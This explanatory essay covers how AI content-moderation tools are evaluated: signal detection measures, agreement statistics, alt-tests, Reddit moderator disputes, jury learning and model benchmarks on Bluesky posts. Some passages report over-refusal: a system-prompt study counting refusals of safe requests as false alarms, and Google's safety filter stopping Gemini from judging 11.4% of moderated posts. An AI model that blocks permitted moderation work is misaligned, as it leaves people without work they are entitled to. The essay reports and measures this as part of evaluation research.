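Suppose the tool gives each post a score, and that the scores of violations and non-violations form two overlapping bell curves. The distance between the centres of the curves, in units of their spread, is the tool's sensitivity, written d′. The position of the threshold is its criterion, c. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains, c measures the threshold from the midpoint between the curves, and a positive value means that the tool is cautious about flagging. The formulas are:

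d′ = z(recall) − z(false-positive rate)

c = −½ × [z(recall) + z(false-positive rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. For the forum tool, z(0.70) is 0.524 and z(0.02) is −2.054, so d′ is 2.578 and c is 0.765.

Suppose the forum lowers the threshold until the tool catches 90% of violations. Its ability to tell violations from other posts, measured by d′, stays the same, but the false-positive rate rises to about 9.7%. The tool now makes 270 correct flags and about 945 wrong ones, so precision drops to 22% and F1 falls from 0.60 to 0.36.

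In the study by Majumdar and colleagues, detailed rules made models flag less and raised their F1 scores. A higher threshold for flagging could have produced some of that gain, even if the models understood the policy no better.

Real scores may not form two equally wide bell curves. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) describes a version that allows unequal widths. It also describes the area under the curve (AUC), which needs no assumption about shape. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen non-violation. Under the bell-curve assumption, the forum tool's AUC is about 0.97, even though nearly half of its flags are wrong at the original threshold.

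Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, used signal detection to study the effects of system prompts, which are a developer's standing instructions to a language model. They gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under eight kinds of system prompt, each at three levels of detail. They counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm.

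Changing the prompt mostly changed the criterion, c. Average c was 0.55 when the prompt stressed answering and 0.30 when it stressed refusing, and it fell for all 13 models. More detailed prompts also made models readier to refuse, lowering c from 0.51 to 0.36, but d′ hardly changed (2.36 for the vaguest prompts and 2.41 for the most detailed). d′ varied widely between models. The study tested refusing requests, which isn't quite the same as judging posts. The three commercial models also answered only 28 to 30 requests each in this part of the study.

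Pinterest's results show that how a model compares with a company's staff can depend on the prompt and the measure used. Tian and colleagues tested GPT-5 with a prompt designed to minimise false positives and with a more balanced one. The model's recall was 10.3 percentage points lower than a single non-expert reviewer's with the first prompt and 13.5 points higher with the second. With the balanced prompt, its F1 score was 3.1 points higher than the reviewer's, but its false-positive rate was also 16.5 points higher.

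Those extra false positives lower F1 only slightly on a balanced test set. On the invented forum, an extra 16.5 points would mean about 1,600 more wrong flags. The real increase would probably be smaller, because Pinterest deliberately fills its set with difficult cases.

### Agreement category by category

Gupta and Tanwisuth had about 2.4 million responses to classify, too many for people to read, so they used a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, as a judge to sort them into six categories. One category was "safe help", meaning limited assistance or a safe alternative to what the user requested.

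Three differently worded versions of the judging prompt agreed well with one another, with an average kappa of 0.747. But this measures the judge's consistency with itself, and all three versions could make the same mistake. So one person labelled 105 responses without seeing the judge's answers, working from written definitions after practising on 30 other responses.

The judge and the rater agreed on 72 of the 105 responses, or 68.6%, with a kappa of 0.564. The agreement was very uneven:

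| Rater's label | Responses | Judge gave the same label |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 38 | 35 |
| Refusal | 21 | 18 |
| Clarification | 15 | 14 |
| Safe help | 27 | 5 |
| Source isolation (treating outside text as data, not instructions) | 4 | 0 |

Outside safe help, the two agreed on 67 of 78 responses, or 86%. The judge was good at three categories and nearly useless at a fourth, but the overall kappa alone would suggest that it was moderately reliable at all of them.

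Some of the disagreements may have been the rater's errors rather than the judge's. The judge had labelled as compliance 15 responses that the rater had labelled as safe help. The researchers re-examined these and found that five clearly declined part of the request and offered an alternative, as the rater had said. Seven showed no refusal or limit, so the rater's label was doubtful. The other three were hard to settle without the user's original request, which neither the judge nor the rater had seen. With only one rater, the researchers also couldn't tell how often two people would have disagreed.

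Whether such a failure matters depends on how the labels are used. The signal detection analysis only distinguished refusals from all other responses, so confusing safe help with compliance did not affect it. However, the judge also labelled six safe-help responses as refusals, which does affect it.

### The human baseline

A kappa of 0.564 may be poor or excellent, depending on how well people do at the same task. The usual comparison is to leave out one labeller and check how often that person agrees with the majority of the others. Repeating this for every labeller gives a human baseline.

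Suppose four people label a set of difficult posts, and each independently gets the right answer 80% of the time. The majority of any three will be right about 90% of the time. The fourth person will agree with that majority only 74% of the time, because either can be wrong. A tool that always gave the right answer would agree with the majority about 90% of the time, well above the human baseline of 74%.

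A tool needs no special insight to predict a majority vote better than most individuals can. It can do so by learning what most people say, because the vote cancels out many of the slips and personal quirks in individual judgements. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proves that, when the score is agreement with the labellers, the best possible judge is one that always predicts their majority vote.

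*From Directions to Regions*, a 2026 study of language models' internal workings, reports an average kappa of only 0.29 between pairs of people on one labelling task, and 0.44 between the model and each person. A new human labeller would probably have agreed with these people less than the model did, so 0.44 is a better result than it looks on its own.

A tool that beats the baseline predicts the group's verdict better than a typical member of the group does, but that verdict may still be wrong. If most labellers wrongly think that a guide dog breaks the restaurant's rule, a tool that repeats their mistake will outscore the one labeller who knows the law. The tool may also be worse than several people working together. At Pinterest, the majority vote of three non-expert reviewers was 3.6 percentage points more accurate than a single reviewer, so a tool could be more accurate than one reviewer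 but less accurate than three.

### Can a model replace a labeller?

Calderon and colleagues turned the human baseline into the alt-test, a statistical test with a yes-or-no result. It needs at least three labellers and usually 50 to 100 items.

The test leaves out each labeller in turn and compares how well that person and the model agree with the others. Suppose Ana is left out, and the other three say "violation", "violation" and "no violation" about a post. If the model says "violation" and Ana says "no violation", the model agrees with two of them and Ana with one, so the post counts for the model. A tie counts for both. The model beats Ana if the share of posts that count for it is significantly higher than her share minus an allowance, and it passes the test if it beats at least half of the labellers.

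The allowance exists because models are cheaper than people. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers and 0.2 for experts, so a model can pass while doing somewhat worse than the people it would replace. The larger allowance for experts makes sense if the aim is to save money, but less so if experts are used because mistakes are serious.

At least one of the six models tested passed on nine of ten datasets. Results varied even within a dataset. When judging photographs of skin lesions, the models passed on questions about colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. A moderation model could likewise pass on nudity but fail on harassment.

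He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, replace one person's labels with the model's and test whether the group's level of agreement stays about the same. A model that makes the group agree more can therefore fail the test, which is a drawback if the aim is to find the most reliable labeller.

Both tests require the same people to label every item, but moderators usually work through different queues. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, a November 2026 paper whose authors include all three creators of the alt-test, remove that requirement. Their test works as follows:

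1. Draw a random sample of items, and choose three human labels for each.
2. Measure agreement among the three, using Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that also works for more than two judges.
3. Replace one of the three labels with the model's, and measure agreement again.
4. Repeat this hundreds of times to see how much the difference varies by chance.

The model passes if the researchers can be confident that it doesn't increase disagreement by more than 10%. If human agreement is 0.60, for example, disagreement is 0.40, and agreement may fall by up to 0.04.

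Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35%). With the best prompt for each combination, they passed in 95 (47%). Every model passed on a set of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a hate-speech dataset with the standard prompt. The task mattered more than the choice of model or prompt, so a good result on one task is weak evidence about another.

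One dataset of everyday photographs had separate correct answers, so the researchers could check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

The test has limits that matter for moderation. It can't detect mistakes that the model shares with the labellers. When people barely agree, even random answers can pass, so Omar and colleagues recommend using it only where human agreement is at least 0.2. A model can also pass overall but fail when tested against one group of labellers. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed against the whole pool of labellers, but three of them failed against the Latinx labellers alone.

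### How a good score misleads

Testing a tool on a sample with an unrealistically high share of violations can inflate its score. Majumdar and colleagues found that one model had an F1 score of 0.60 on random Bluesky posts, 2.7% of which were unsafe, and 0.92 on posts that Bluesky had already moderated.

Evaluators need to oversample violations, because violations are rare and a random sample of posts would contain very few. They can correct for the oversampling if they know each post's chance of selection. Suppose the forum checks all 404 flagged posts and a random tenth of the 9,596 unflagged ones, and finds 9 missed violations in that tenth. Without a correction, the tool appears to have caught 210 of 219 violations, a recall of 96%. But each missed violation in the sample represents ten among all the unflagged posts, so the best estimate is 210 of 300, or 70%. The estimate is still rough,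 because finding 9 missed violations is compatible with a true recall from about 55% to 84%. Dobi and colleagues use the same principle at Pinterest, where sampling likely violations more heavily raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

A tool may also have been trained on the test data. Language models learn from huge collections of text, which can include published datasets and their labels, and Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected some of their results. A milder problem arises when engineers repeatedly adjust a prompt and check it against the same test set, as Pinterest's do with the Golden Set, because they may end up with a prompt that suits those posts in particular. Pinterest also scores its models separately on newly added posts, which should show whether the improvement carries over.

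The people who build a tool sometimes also decide the correct answers used to test it. They choose the cases, interpret the rule and settle disputes, and even in good faith they may favour the interpretation they built into the tool. Majumdar and colleagues had less reason to be biased because they were testing other companies' models. But Bluesky doesn't publish its instructions to human moderators, so some of the decisions the researchers counted as Bluesky's mistakes could be correct under those instructions.

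Finally, the answer key may come from another model. This saves a lot of money, but if the two models make the same mistakes, those mistakes are counted as correct. Suppose a second model labels the forum's 10,000 posts. It misses the same 90 violations as the tool, flags 97 of the harmless posts that the tool wrongly flagged, and labels the rest correctly. Measured against these labels, the tool's recall rises from 70% to 100%, its precision from 52% to 76% and its F1 score from 0.60 to 0.86. To detect the problem, the forum would need people to label some of the posts, including ones that neither model flagged.

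## Whose judgement should a tool match when people disagree?

An answer key needs one correct label for each post, but the people who enforce a platform's rules often overrule one another. Some Reddit communities publish logs of their volunteer moderators' actions, so researchers can study disagreement over real posts as well as in labelling exercises.

### When moderators overrule each other

*The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.3 million approvals and removals over five years in 24 of these communities. It counted a comment as disputed if at least two moderators, human or bot, took opposite actions on it. In one dispute, Reddit's AutoModerator removed a comment because of a word it contained, one person restored it, and another removed it again.

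Disputed cases accounted for 13.5% of all actions. The researchers describe this as one case in seven, but the share of comments must be lower because every disputed comment has at least two actions. The 578,251 actions in disputed cases involve at most about 289,000 comments, just under 8% of the 3.7 million.

Alipour and colleagues report that 46% of the disputed cases involved a bot, but also that 87% of disputes began with a bot's action and ended with a person's. These figures are hard to reconcile unless the 46% is the share of actions that bots took. In a typical dispute a bot acts once and a person acts once, so bots could be involved in most disputes while taking only about half the actions.

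In most of these disputes, a person reversed a bot's removal of a comment. When a bot acted first, it removed the comment 95% of the time, whereas when a person acted first, they approved it 69% of the time. In 93% of the disputes that went from a bot to a person, the bot removed the comment and a person then restored it. One bot removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because a filter for transgender topics matched the letters "tren".

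Moderators gave usable reasons for only 594,000 comments, but among these, some rules attracted more disputes than others. Trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases but only 5% of undisputed ones. Hate speech, harassment and brigading, in which a group from one community sets out to disrupt or manipulate another's discussions, were also more common among disputed cases. Rules about format and links rarely led to disputes. Anyone can check whether a comment is too short, but a moderator trying to identify a troll has to guess whether the person is sincere.

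An undisputed decision isn't necessarily correct. In political communities, AutoModerator removed harmless comments such as "I'm scrolling comments like an idiot", and moderators rarely stepped in. The log also shows a dispute only if a second moderator looks at the comment and acts. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of one popular Reddit community whose moderators disagreed with each other about 29% of removed posts.

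Alipour and colleagues also gave six language models 24,000 of the cases, with each community's description and rules, and asked whether to approve or remove each comment. They treated the last action in the log as the correct answer. They scored the models by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for approvals and removals. The whole sample had equal numbers of each, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

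| Cases | Lowest and highest score among the six models |
|---|---|
| Undisputed, people only | 0.58–0.61 |
| Disputed, with a bot | 0.56–0.60 |
| Disputed, people only | 0.39–0.52 |
| Undisputed, with a bot | 0.38–0.51 |

When people disagreed, the models did about as well as guessing or worse. Even 0.61 is a poor score, and one likely reason is that the models saw each comment without the conversation around it. For example, moderators removed a comment that began "Glad to see we're on our way back up!", and the reason isn't clear from those words.

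The researchers argue that disputes between people are inherently harder to judge, and that better models may not be enough. To measure difficulty, they trained a separate classifier and checked how much reading a comment raised the probability it gave to the final decision. If the probability rises from 50% to 90%, the comment supplies log2(0.9 / 0.5) = 0.85 bits of information. If it falls to 10%, the result is −2.3 bits, so the text was misleading. Comments that people disagreed about generally scored lower than undisputed ones. This shows that the text alone gave one classifier little information about the decision. A model that could also read the thread and the community's past decisions might do better.

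The study has other limits. The communities chose to publish their logs and are mostly political or controversial, so the rates may not be typical of Reddit. The researchers excluded everything after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so the bots were older tools, often keyword filters. The six models, which include GPT-5 Mini and a version of Gemini Flash, are also weaker than the best models of late 2026. The researchers also treated the last action as correct, but moderators who reversed a colleague had on average served only 51 days longer, which is weak evidence that they knew better.

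### Four sources of disagreement

A split between moderators can have several causes, and each calls for a different remedy. The staff of the restaurant with the "No dogs allowed" sign could disagree for any of these reasons:

| Source | Example | Would more labels help? | Would a clearer policy help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | A waiter mistakes a cat in a carrier for a dog | Yes, if people make different mistakes | Rarely |
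| Ambiguity in the case | Nobody knows whether a dog is a trained guide dog | No, but more facts would | Rarely |
| Ambiguity in the rule | A customer brings a wolfdog, a cross between a wolf and a dog | They can reveal the problem | Yes |
| Conflict of values | One waiter cares most about customers with allergies, another about a lonely regular who brings his old spaniel | They can measure the split | It can settle what staff do, but not what they think |

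Companies often deal with labellers' errors by having several people label each item and combining their answers, according to *When Annotators Disagree*. This doesn't work when the case itself is ambiguous, because the extra labellers are missing the same information as the first. Twenty more people could read "The man with the parrot is a pig" without learning that the writer is the man's brother.

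*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes two ways a rule can be unclear, ambiguity and vagueness. "Harmful" is ambiguous because it could mean physical, emotional or reputational harm. Policy writers can fix this by stating which kind they mean. But if they choose emotional harm, the rule is still vague, because moderators have to decide how upsetting a post must be to count. Worked examples can settle some borderline cases, but new ones will keep appearing.

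This may explain why the short definition did not produce agreement in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues. Gordon and colleagues also cite a study in which giving labellers a definition of hate speech did little to improve their agreement.

People can also agree on the facts and the wording and still reach different decisions. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, point out that judges using the same statutes and precedents can disagree because they weigh text, purpose, precedent and moral principle differently. If a platform tells its labellers which value comes first, they will probably agree more often, but its users may be as divided as before. High agreement among labellers who follow detailed guidelines is therefore evidence that the guidelines are clear, but not that people accept them.

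A three-to-two vote looks the same whatever caused the disagreement. An organisation can look for the cause by asking the same people again later, to catch slips, or by showing them the whole conversation, to see whether they were missing facts. If they still disagree, the cause is probably the rule or the labellers' values.

Researchers use the term "human label variation" for systematic differences between labellers. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023) advocate an approach they call perspectivism, which keeps this variation in the data instead of removing it by majority vote. The main technical methods differ in how much variation they keep, and each rests on an assumption about whose opinion counts.

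### From majority votes to chosen juries

The simplest method is to take a majority vote among the labellers, which counts each of them equally but excludes everyone else. If a company hires its labellers from one country, their majority opinion becomes the standard for users everywhere.

In 2021, Gordon and colleagues worked out how much disagreement a majority vote can hide. Their method compares a tool's decision with each person's settled view, meaning the answer that person would give most often if asked repeatedly:

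1. Ask some people the same question twice. If a person departs from their settled view with probability p, their two answers will differ with probability 2p(1 − p). If answers differ 18% of the time, p is 10%.
2. Correct the vote for these slips. Suppose 30% of labellers call a comment acceptable and 70% call it toxic. The share whose settled view is "acceptable" is (0.30 − 0.10) / (1 − 2 × 0.10) = 25%.
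3. Compare the tool's answer with everyone's settled view. If the tool says "toxic", 75% of people agree with it, and no other answer would satisfy more of them.

Gordon and colleagues calculated that, on a popular set of online comments labelled for toxicity, even a perfect predictor of the majority vote would have an AUC of only 0.73 when scored against people's settled views. Models had reached 0.95 without this correction, which made the task look nearly solved. The correction made little difference for standard tasks such as recognising objects in photographs.

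The 0.73 ceiling depends on the labels, so a model better than the outdated 2021 classifiers would face the same ceiling on the same data. Detailed guidelines could raise it by making labellers agree more. The corrected score still weights every labeller's view equally, so it is better suited to a platform that wants to please its users than to one that wants to enforce a written policy.

A developer can also keep all the labels and train the model to predict how people's answers will split, for example that 60% would call a post intolerant. Ruiz and colleagues scored such predictions on 300 TikTok posts related to a German state election, using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted share and the actual one. If three out of five people call a post intolerant, a model that predicts 60% scores a perfect 0, while one that predicts 100% scores (1 − 0.6)²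 = 0.16.

Larger models were not always better at this. On intolerance, the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 scored 0.17 and the 27-billion-parameter one scored 0.31. The researchers suggest that training models to follow instructions may make them too confident where people are divided. They tested only two families of models on a small set of posts, so this explanation is tentative.

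A platform that predicts the spread of judgements can estimate how many people would object to a post, but not who they are or whether to remove it. Someone still has to choose a threshold. Removing posts that at least half of people would call intolerant is a return to majority vote, while removing posts that a quarter would call intolerant lets a minority get posts removed.

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, went further by modelling each labeller separately and letting the developer choose whose predicted opinions count. Their data contained 107,620 comments, each rated by five people from a pool of 17,280, who also gave details such as their gender, race and politics. The method has four steps:

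1. Train a model to predict how each person in the pool would rate a new comment. This resembles a film recommendation system, and it uses the comment's text, the groups the person belongs to and that person's own past ratings.
2. Choose the make-up of a jury, such as six women and six men.
3. Draw people at random from the pool to fill the seats, predict their ratings and combine them into a verdict.
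4. Repeat the draw many times, take the median result and report how often the juries agreed with it.

The choice of jury can reverse a decision even if nobody's opinion changes. Suppose 90% of the forum's labellers have never been harassed online, and 30% of that group would call the parrot post an insult. The other 10% have been harassed, and 90% of them would call it an insult. Across the whole pool, 36% would find a violation, so the post would stay up. On a jury split evenly between the two groups, an average of 60% would, so the post would usually come down.

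In one study, 18 moderators of online communities chose juries to judge whether comments were toxic. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the juries implied by the original dataset, and 31.5 times as many non-binary members. The moderators' juries changed the outcome for 14% of the comments. This shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new decisions were better.

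A chosen jury may be useful when some people know more about a harm than others do. Members of a minority may recognise a coded insult that most labellers would miss, or a slur that their community has reclaimed. But the tool only predicts how the jurors would rate a post, and the jurors themselves have not read it, heard each other's arguments or agreed to serve. The predictions also missed individual people's ratings by an average of 0.62 points on a scale from 0 to 4, although a standard model missed them by 1.05.

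Jury learning also gives considerable power to whoever picks the jury. Gordon and colleagues make developers responsible for this choice and suggest that they involve the community. A developer could still try different juries until one gives the verdict they want. The method makes the choice of jury visible, but it cannot establish who has the right to choose.

### Do language models hide the disagreement?

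A language model that reads a policy can give a verdict without any human labels, so the platform may have no split vote to show that people disagree. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it ambiguity collapse when a term has several legitimate meanings and the model applies just one, bypassing the process by which people would normally argue about the meaning.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of an Iowa school district that used ChatGPT in 2023 to check its library for books depicting "sex acts". The Bible is a borderline case because it contains passages that refer to sex. A yes or no answer hides that the case is borderline, so the district may never learn that it had a choice. They argue that the problem would remain even if every model gave the same answer. It might even get worse, because the agreement would make one reading look like the only correct one.

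Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, tested whether models reproduce a split between experts. Three trained examiners and 26 language models marked the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam. The examiners and models all received the question, a reference answer and the official grading regulation.

The regulation combines two judgements, one about whether the conclusion is correct and one about the quality of the reasoning. A correct conclusion with unusable reasoning gets 0 or 1 out of 10, while one with good reasoning gets 7 or 8. On three of the answers, the candidate reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the law that decided the question. The regulation doesn't explain how serious that omission is. One examiner treated it as fatal, but the other two gave credit for the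 rest of the reasoning:

| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Examiner B | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Examiner C | 8 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 5.5 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |

22 of the 26 models gave these three answers an average of at least 5 marks, which the researchers count as in or near the majority's range. Three models' averages fell between the two readings. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to Examiner A, with an average of 2.3, though it gave one of the answers 5.5. If the models had split as the examiners did, eight or nine would have taken the strict reading.

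However, some models described as "near the majority" still differed from it. Only 16 models had averages within the two lenient examiners' range of 6 to 8. On the first answer, the three models in the table gave marks between 5.5 and 6 and called the reasoning "acceptable", while the lenient examiners called it good. The examiners' average for that answer was 5.3, which fits neither of their readings. Some models may therefore have compromised instead of siding with the majority.

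The split also distorts the measures of agreement. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 among the three models in the table and only 0.36 among the examiners, which makes the models look much more reliable. Without the three disputed answers, alpha is 0.79 for the models and 0.73 for the examiners. Akarajaradwong and colleagues warn that choosing the model that agrees best with a panel of experts tends to screen out any model whose judgements match the minority's.

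The evidence comes from only three answers to one question, and from one dissenting examiner. It is hard to tell whether Examiner A holds a view that many Thai lawyers share or just marks strictly. The models also had to give a single mark, so they could not separately report that the regulation was unclear.

Models can express more doubt when given a way to do so. Zheng and colleagues asked ten models to classify the legal philosophy behind 220 US Supreme Court opinions, such as whether an opinion relied on a law's text or its purpose. For each question, the models could choose either side or "Unknown/Hard to Say". Three people with legal training had answered the same questions. Every model chose "Hard to Say" more often when the people had split two to one than when they were unanimous, and most often when all three had given different answers.

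This suggests that part of ambiguity collapse comes from asking for a single verdict. But the test's design partly explains the result. With only three options, three different answers must include one "Hard to Say", so the models sometimes matched one person's label. Classifying a judge's reasoning is also a different task from deciding whether someone broke a rule.

### The need for one ruling

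An institution has to decide even when reasonable people disagree, and it should treat similar cases alike. A restaurant, for example, must either admit a wolfdog or turn it away. Gordon and colleagues observed in 2021 that a platform must likewise either remove a comment or leave it up, so even a model that predicts the spread of opinion perfectly will produce decisions that many people reject. On this view, applying a rule means choosing one reading of it.

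Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to choose one interpretation, but they object to how it chooses. When a court interprets an unclear law, an identifiable judge gives reasons, and the losing side can often appeal. A model can apply an interpretation that nobody has approved to millions of cases, and people may take its confident answer as final.

An institution can give one ruling without hiding the disagreement. The US Supreme Court does this when it publishes dissenting opinions with its decision. The Thai Bar Council could amend its regulation to state whether leaving out a decisive section is fatal. One of the two readings would then be a mistake. A platform could choose a reading, write it into the policy and keep a record of the cases that divided its moderators.

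Alipour and colleagues suggest sending cases that the policy doesn't settle to several moderators or to more experienced ones. The platform first has to find those cases. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a system in which a model judges each case against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the case goes back to the people who write the policy. This can catch wording that confuses the model, but it would miss a case where the model reads every version the same way and people do not.

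## How closely do current models match human moderators?

The models in the Reddit study saw only a community's description and rules, but a large platform's written policy gives a model much more to apply. Majumdar and colleagues tested models on such a policy with ModerationBench, a set of 4,000 Bluesky posts, and compared the models with Bluesky's own moderation system.

### Four thousand Bluesky posts

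The researchers collected 1.14 billion public posts from March to December 2025, along with posts from verified organisations. From these they chose four sets of 1,000:

- Random posts, which show how common violations are in ordinary traffic.
- Moderated posts, which Bluesky had labelled, spread evenly over nine labels such as "porn", "rude" and "threat".
- Near-moderated posts, which had no label but closely resembled the moderated ones.
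- Safe posts, from organisations such as news outlets, universities and governments.

Two of the researchers labelled every post using Bluesky's published definitions, after practising on 100 posts and writing down how to handle borderline cases. Their kappa over all 4,000 posts was 0.813. This is high, but the 4,000 included 1,000 safe posts that nobody disputed. The two researchers disagreed about 31 of the random posts, more than the number finally counted as violations. These figures imply a kappa of at most about 0.6 on the random posts alone. Across all the sets, most disagreements were about rudeness, intolerance or threats.

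The team included no expert moderators and judged each post without the surrounding conversation. The scores therefore measure how well models match careful researchers who apply the public policy.

### Results on random posts

The table shows how four models did on random posts when they had the full policy. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Violations found | Violations missed | Wrong flags |
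|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 16 | 8 | 13 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 16 | 8 | 22 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 15 | 9 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 14 | 10 | 31 |
| Bluesky's system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 3 | 21 | 0 |

The best model missed a third of the violations, and nearly half of its flags were wrong. Because there were so few violations, the model's true recall could be anywhere from about 47% to 82%.

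The counts in the table assume 24 violations, although Majumdar and colleagues report that 2.7% of the 1,000 random posts were unsafe. Elsewhere they give 2.4%, and the published recall figures fit only 24. One model had a recall of 0.50, for example, which is impossible with 27 violations. The published flagging rates also fit a total of 988 posts, so a dozen posts may have dropped out before scoring. (At the same rates, 27 violations would mean about 18 found, 9 missed and 15 wrong flags.)

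The figures for Bluesky's system are less certain because the paper gives the system's flagging rate on random posts as 0.6% in one place and 0.3% in another. The published recall and F1 match three correct flags out of 24 violations. Six correct flags out of 27 would give a recall of 22% and an F1 of 0.36. The researchers' claim that the best model nearly triples Bluesky's F1 depends on the lower count, but Bluesky missed most of the violations on either count.

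The system's design partly explains this low recall. Bluesky's software relies on Hive, a commercial image classifier, and adds a label only when a score passes a fixed threshold, such as 0.96 for self-harm. The people who handle rudeness, intolerance and threats can't read hundreds of millions of posts. The models had the advantage of reading every post in the test.

### Why scores rise on moderated posts

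Gemini's F1 score was 0.83 on near-moderated posts and 0.92 on moderated ones, but these sets contain far more violations, which makes a high score easier to reach. Each of the four models scored 0.92 on moderated posts, where flagging every post would have scored 0.91.

The errors are more informative than F1 here, and the labellers' disagreements provide a rough human baseline. Each time the two labellers disagreed, one of them differed from the final answer, so with 31 disagreements on random posts, they averaged about 16 errors each.

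| Set | Violations | Missed by Gemini | Wrongly flagged by Gemini | Average errors per labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 24 | 8 | 13 | 16 |
| Near-moderated | 346 | about 45 | about 75 | 60 |
| Moderated | 837 | about 25 | about 110 | 82 |
| Safe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini made more errors than the average labeller in every set except the safe posts, and about twice as many on near-moderated posts. The comparison favours the labellers because their own answers were used to help determine what counted as correct.

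Gemini also wrongly flagged about 110 of the 163 posts that Bluesky's system had moderated but the researchers judged harmless. A platform that used such a model to review its existing labels would therefore correct only about a third of its false positives.

### Detailed rules and past decisions

Bluesky's short definitions are broad, which helps to explain why models over-flagged when given nothing else. The definition of "rude" covers crude language and disrespectful comments "without constructive purpose", and a model could apply that to someone swearing at a broken printer. The detailed rules make exceptions for harsh criticism that has some substance and for crude language about a situation or an object. Other notes exclude hyperbole and dark humour from "threat".

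These details changed few decisions. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 each gave about 95% of random posts the same verdict however much of the policy they were given. But only 24 posts were violations, so removing ten or twenty wrong flags raises precision a lot.

Some of the improvement may come from telling the models how the researchers read the policy. The team had no access to Bluesky's internal instructions, so they assembled the detailed rules from Hive's documentation and Bluesky's transparency report, with help from the language model Claude Sonnet. The labellers treated humour and untargeted strong language as safe, and the detailed rules contain similar exceptions.

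The tests with past decisions gave the models ten posts for each label and ten safe posts instead of the detailed rules. Typical examples of each label worked best. With these, Gemini's F1 was 0.59, almost the same as with the written policy. Gemma found 22 of the 24 violations instead of 16, but its wrong flags rose from 22 to 48.

Showing the models the examples most similar to the post under review worked much worse than showing them typical examples. Across ten models, the false-positive rate on random posts was 28.7%, compared with 13.6% for typical examples. Wrong "rude" labels more than doubled. The models seem to have matched superficial features of the post to the violations in the examples.

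The past decisions were also unreliable, since the researchers judged about one in six of Bluesky's labels to be wrong. Using them was expensive because each request had to include many posts and images. Typical examples cost 2.7 times as much to use as the written policy for Gemini and 32 times as much for GPT-5.6 Terra. In this part of the study, Google's safety filter also stopped Gemini from judging 11.4% of the moderated posts, many of them sexual. None of the open-weight models refused to judge posts when given the written policy.

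### What models cite when they disagree

Majumdar and colleagues asked Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 to quote the parts of the policy that supported their decisions on moderated posts. Each model cited only about half of the policy's 177 rules. The models cited more similar rules when they agreed on a label. The rank correlation between how often each model cited each rule was 0.82 when they agreed and 0.58 when they disagreed.

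In cases that Gemma labeled rude and Qwen labeled safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions. Gemma labeled the post "Punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie" a threat, quoting the ban on promoting violence, while Qwen labeled it safe, quoting the permission for vigorous debate.

Two researchers then judged which model had made the better decision in each disagreement. Their agreement was low (kappa 0.27), and in the rude-or-safe cases they preferred the same decision 40% of the time. A more capable model can't match people better on these posts until people agree about the answer. The models supplied the quotations after deciding, so the quotations may be justifications rather than the reasons for the decisions.

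### Specialised safety models

Some developers train models specifically to detect unsafe requests to chatbots and unsafe replies. Majumdar and colleagues tested two of these on Bluesky posts, and both did worse than general-purpose models from the same families.

| Model, with the policy it used | Violations found (of 24) | Wrong flags | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, its own policy | 10 | 104 | 0.14 |
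| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky's policy | 12 | 62 | 0.24 |
| Llama 4 Scout, Bluesky's policy | 20 | 46 | 0.44 |
| Shieldstral, Bluesky's policy | 23 | 315 | 0.13 |
| Mistral, Bluesky's policy | 21 | 75 | 0.35 |

Llama Guard's developers trained it from Llama 4 Scout to detect a fixed list of harms, which differs from Bluesky's. Comparing the two models therefore shows what the specialisation made worse. Putting Bluesky's policy in the prompt helped, but Llama Guard still missed targeted insults and non-sexual nudity that the policy explicitly covers. The researchers conclude that training a model on one list of harms makes it hard to redirect to another.

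Shieldstral, which its developers designed to accept any policy, has the opposite problem. It found nearly every violation but flagged a third of all random posts. The researchers had to ask it about ten kinds of harm separately, and they counted a post as unsafe if any answer was yes. This lets mistaken yeses accumulate, which may partly explain the over-flagging. Both safety models are also much smaller than the general models, so specialisation may not explain the whole difference.

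### Language models as measuring instruments

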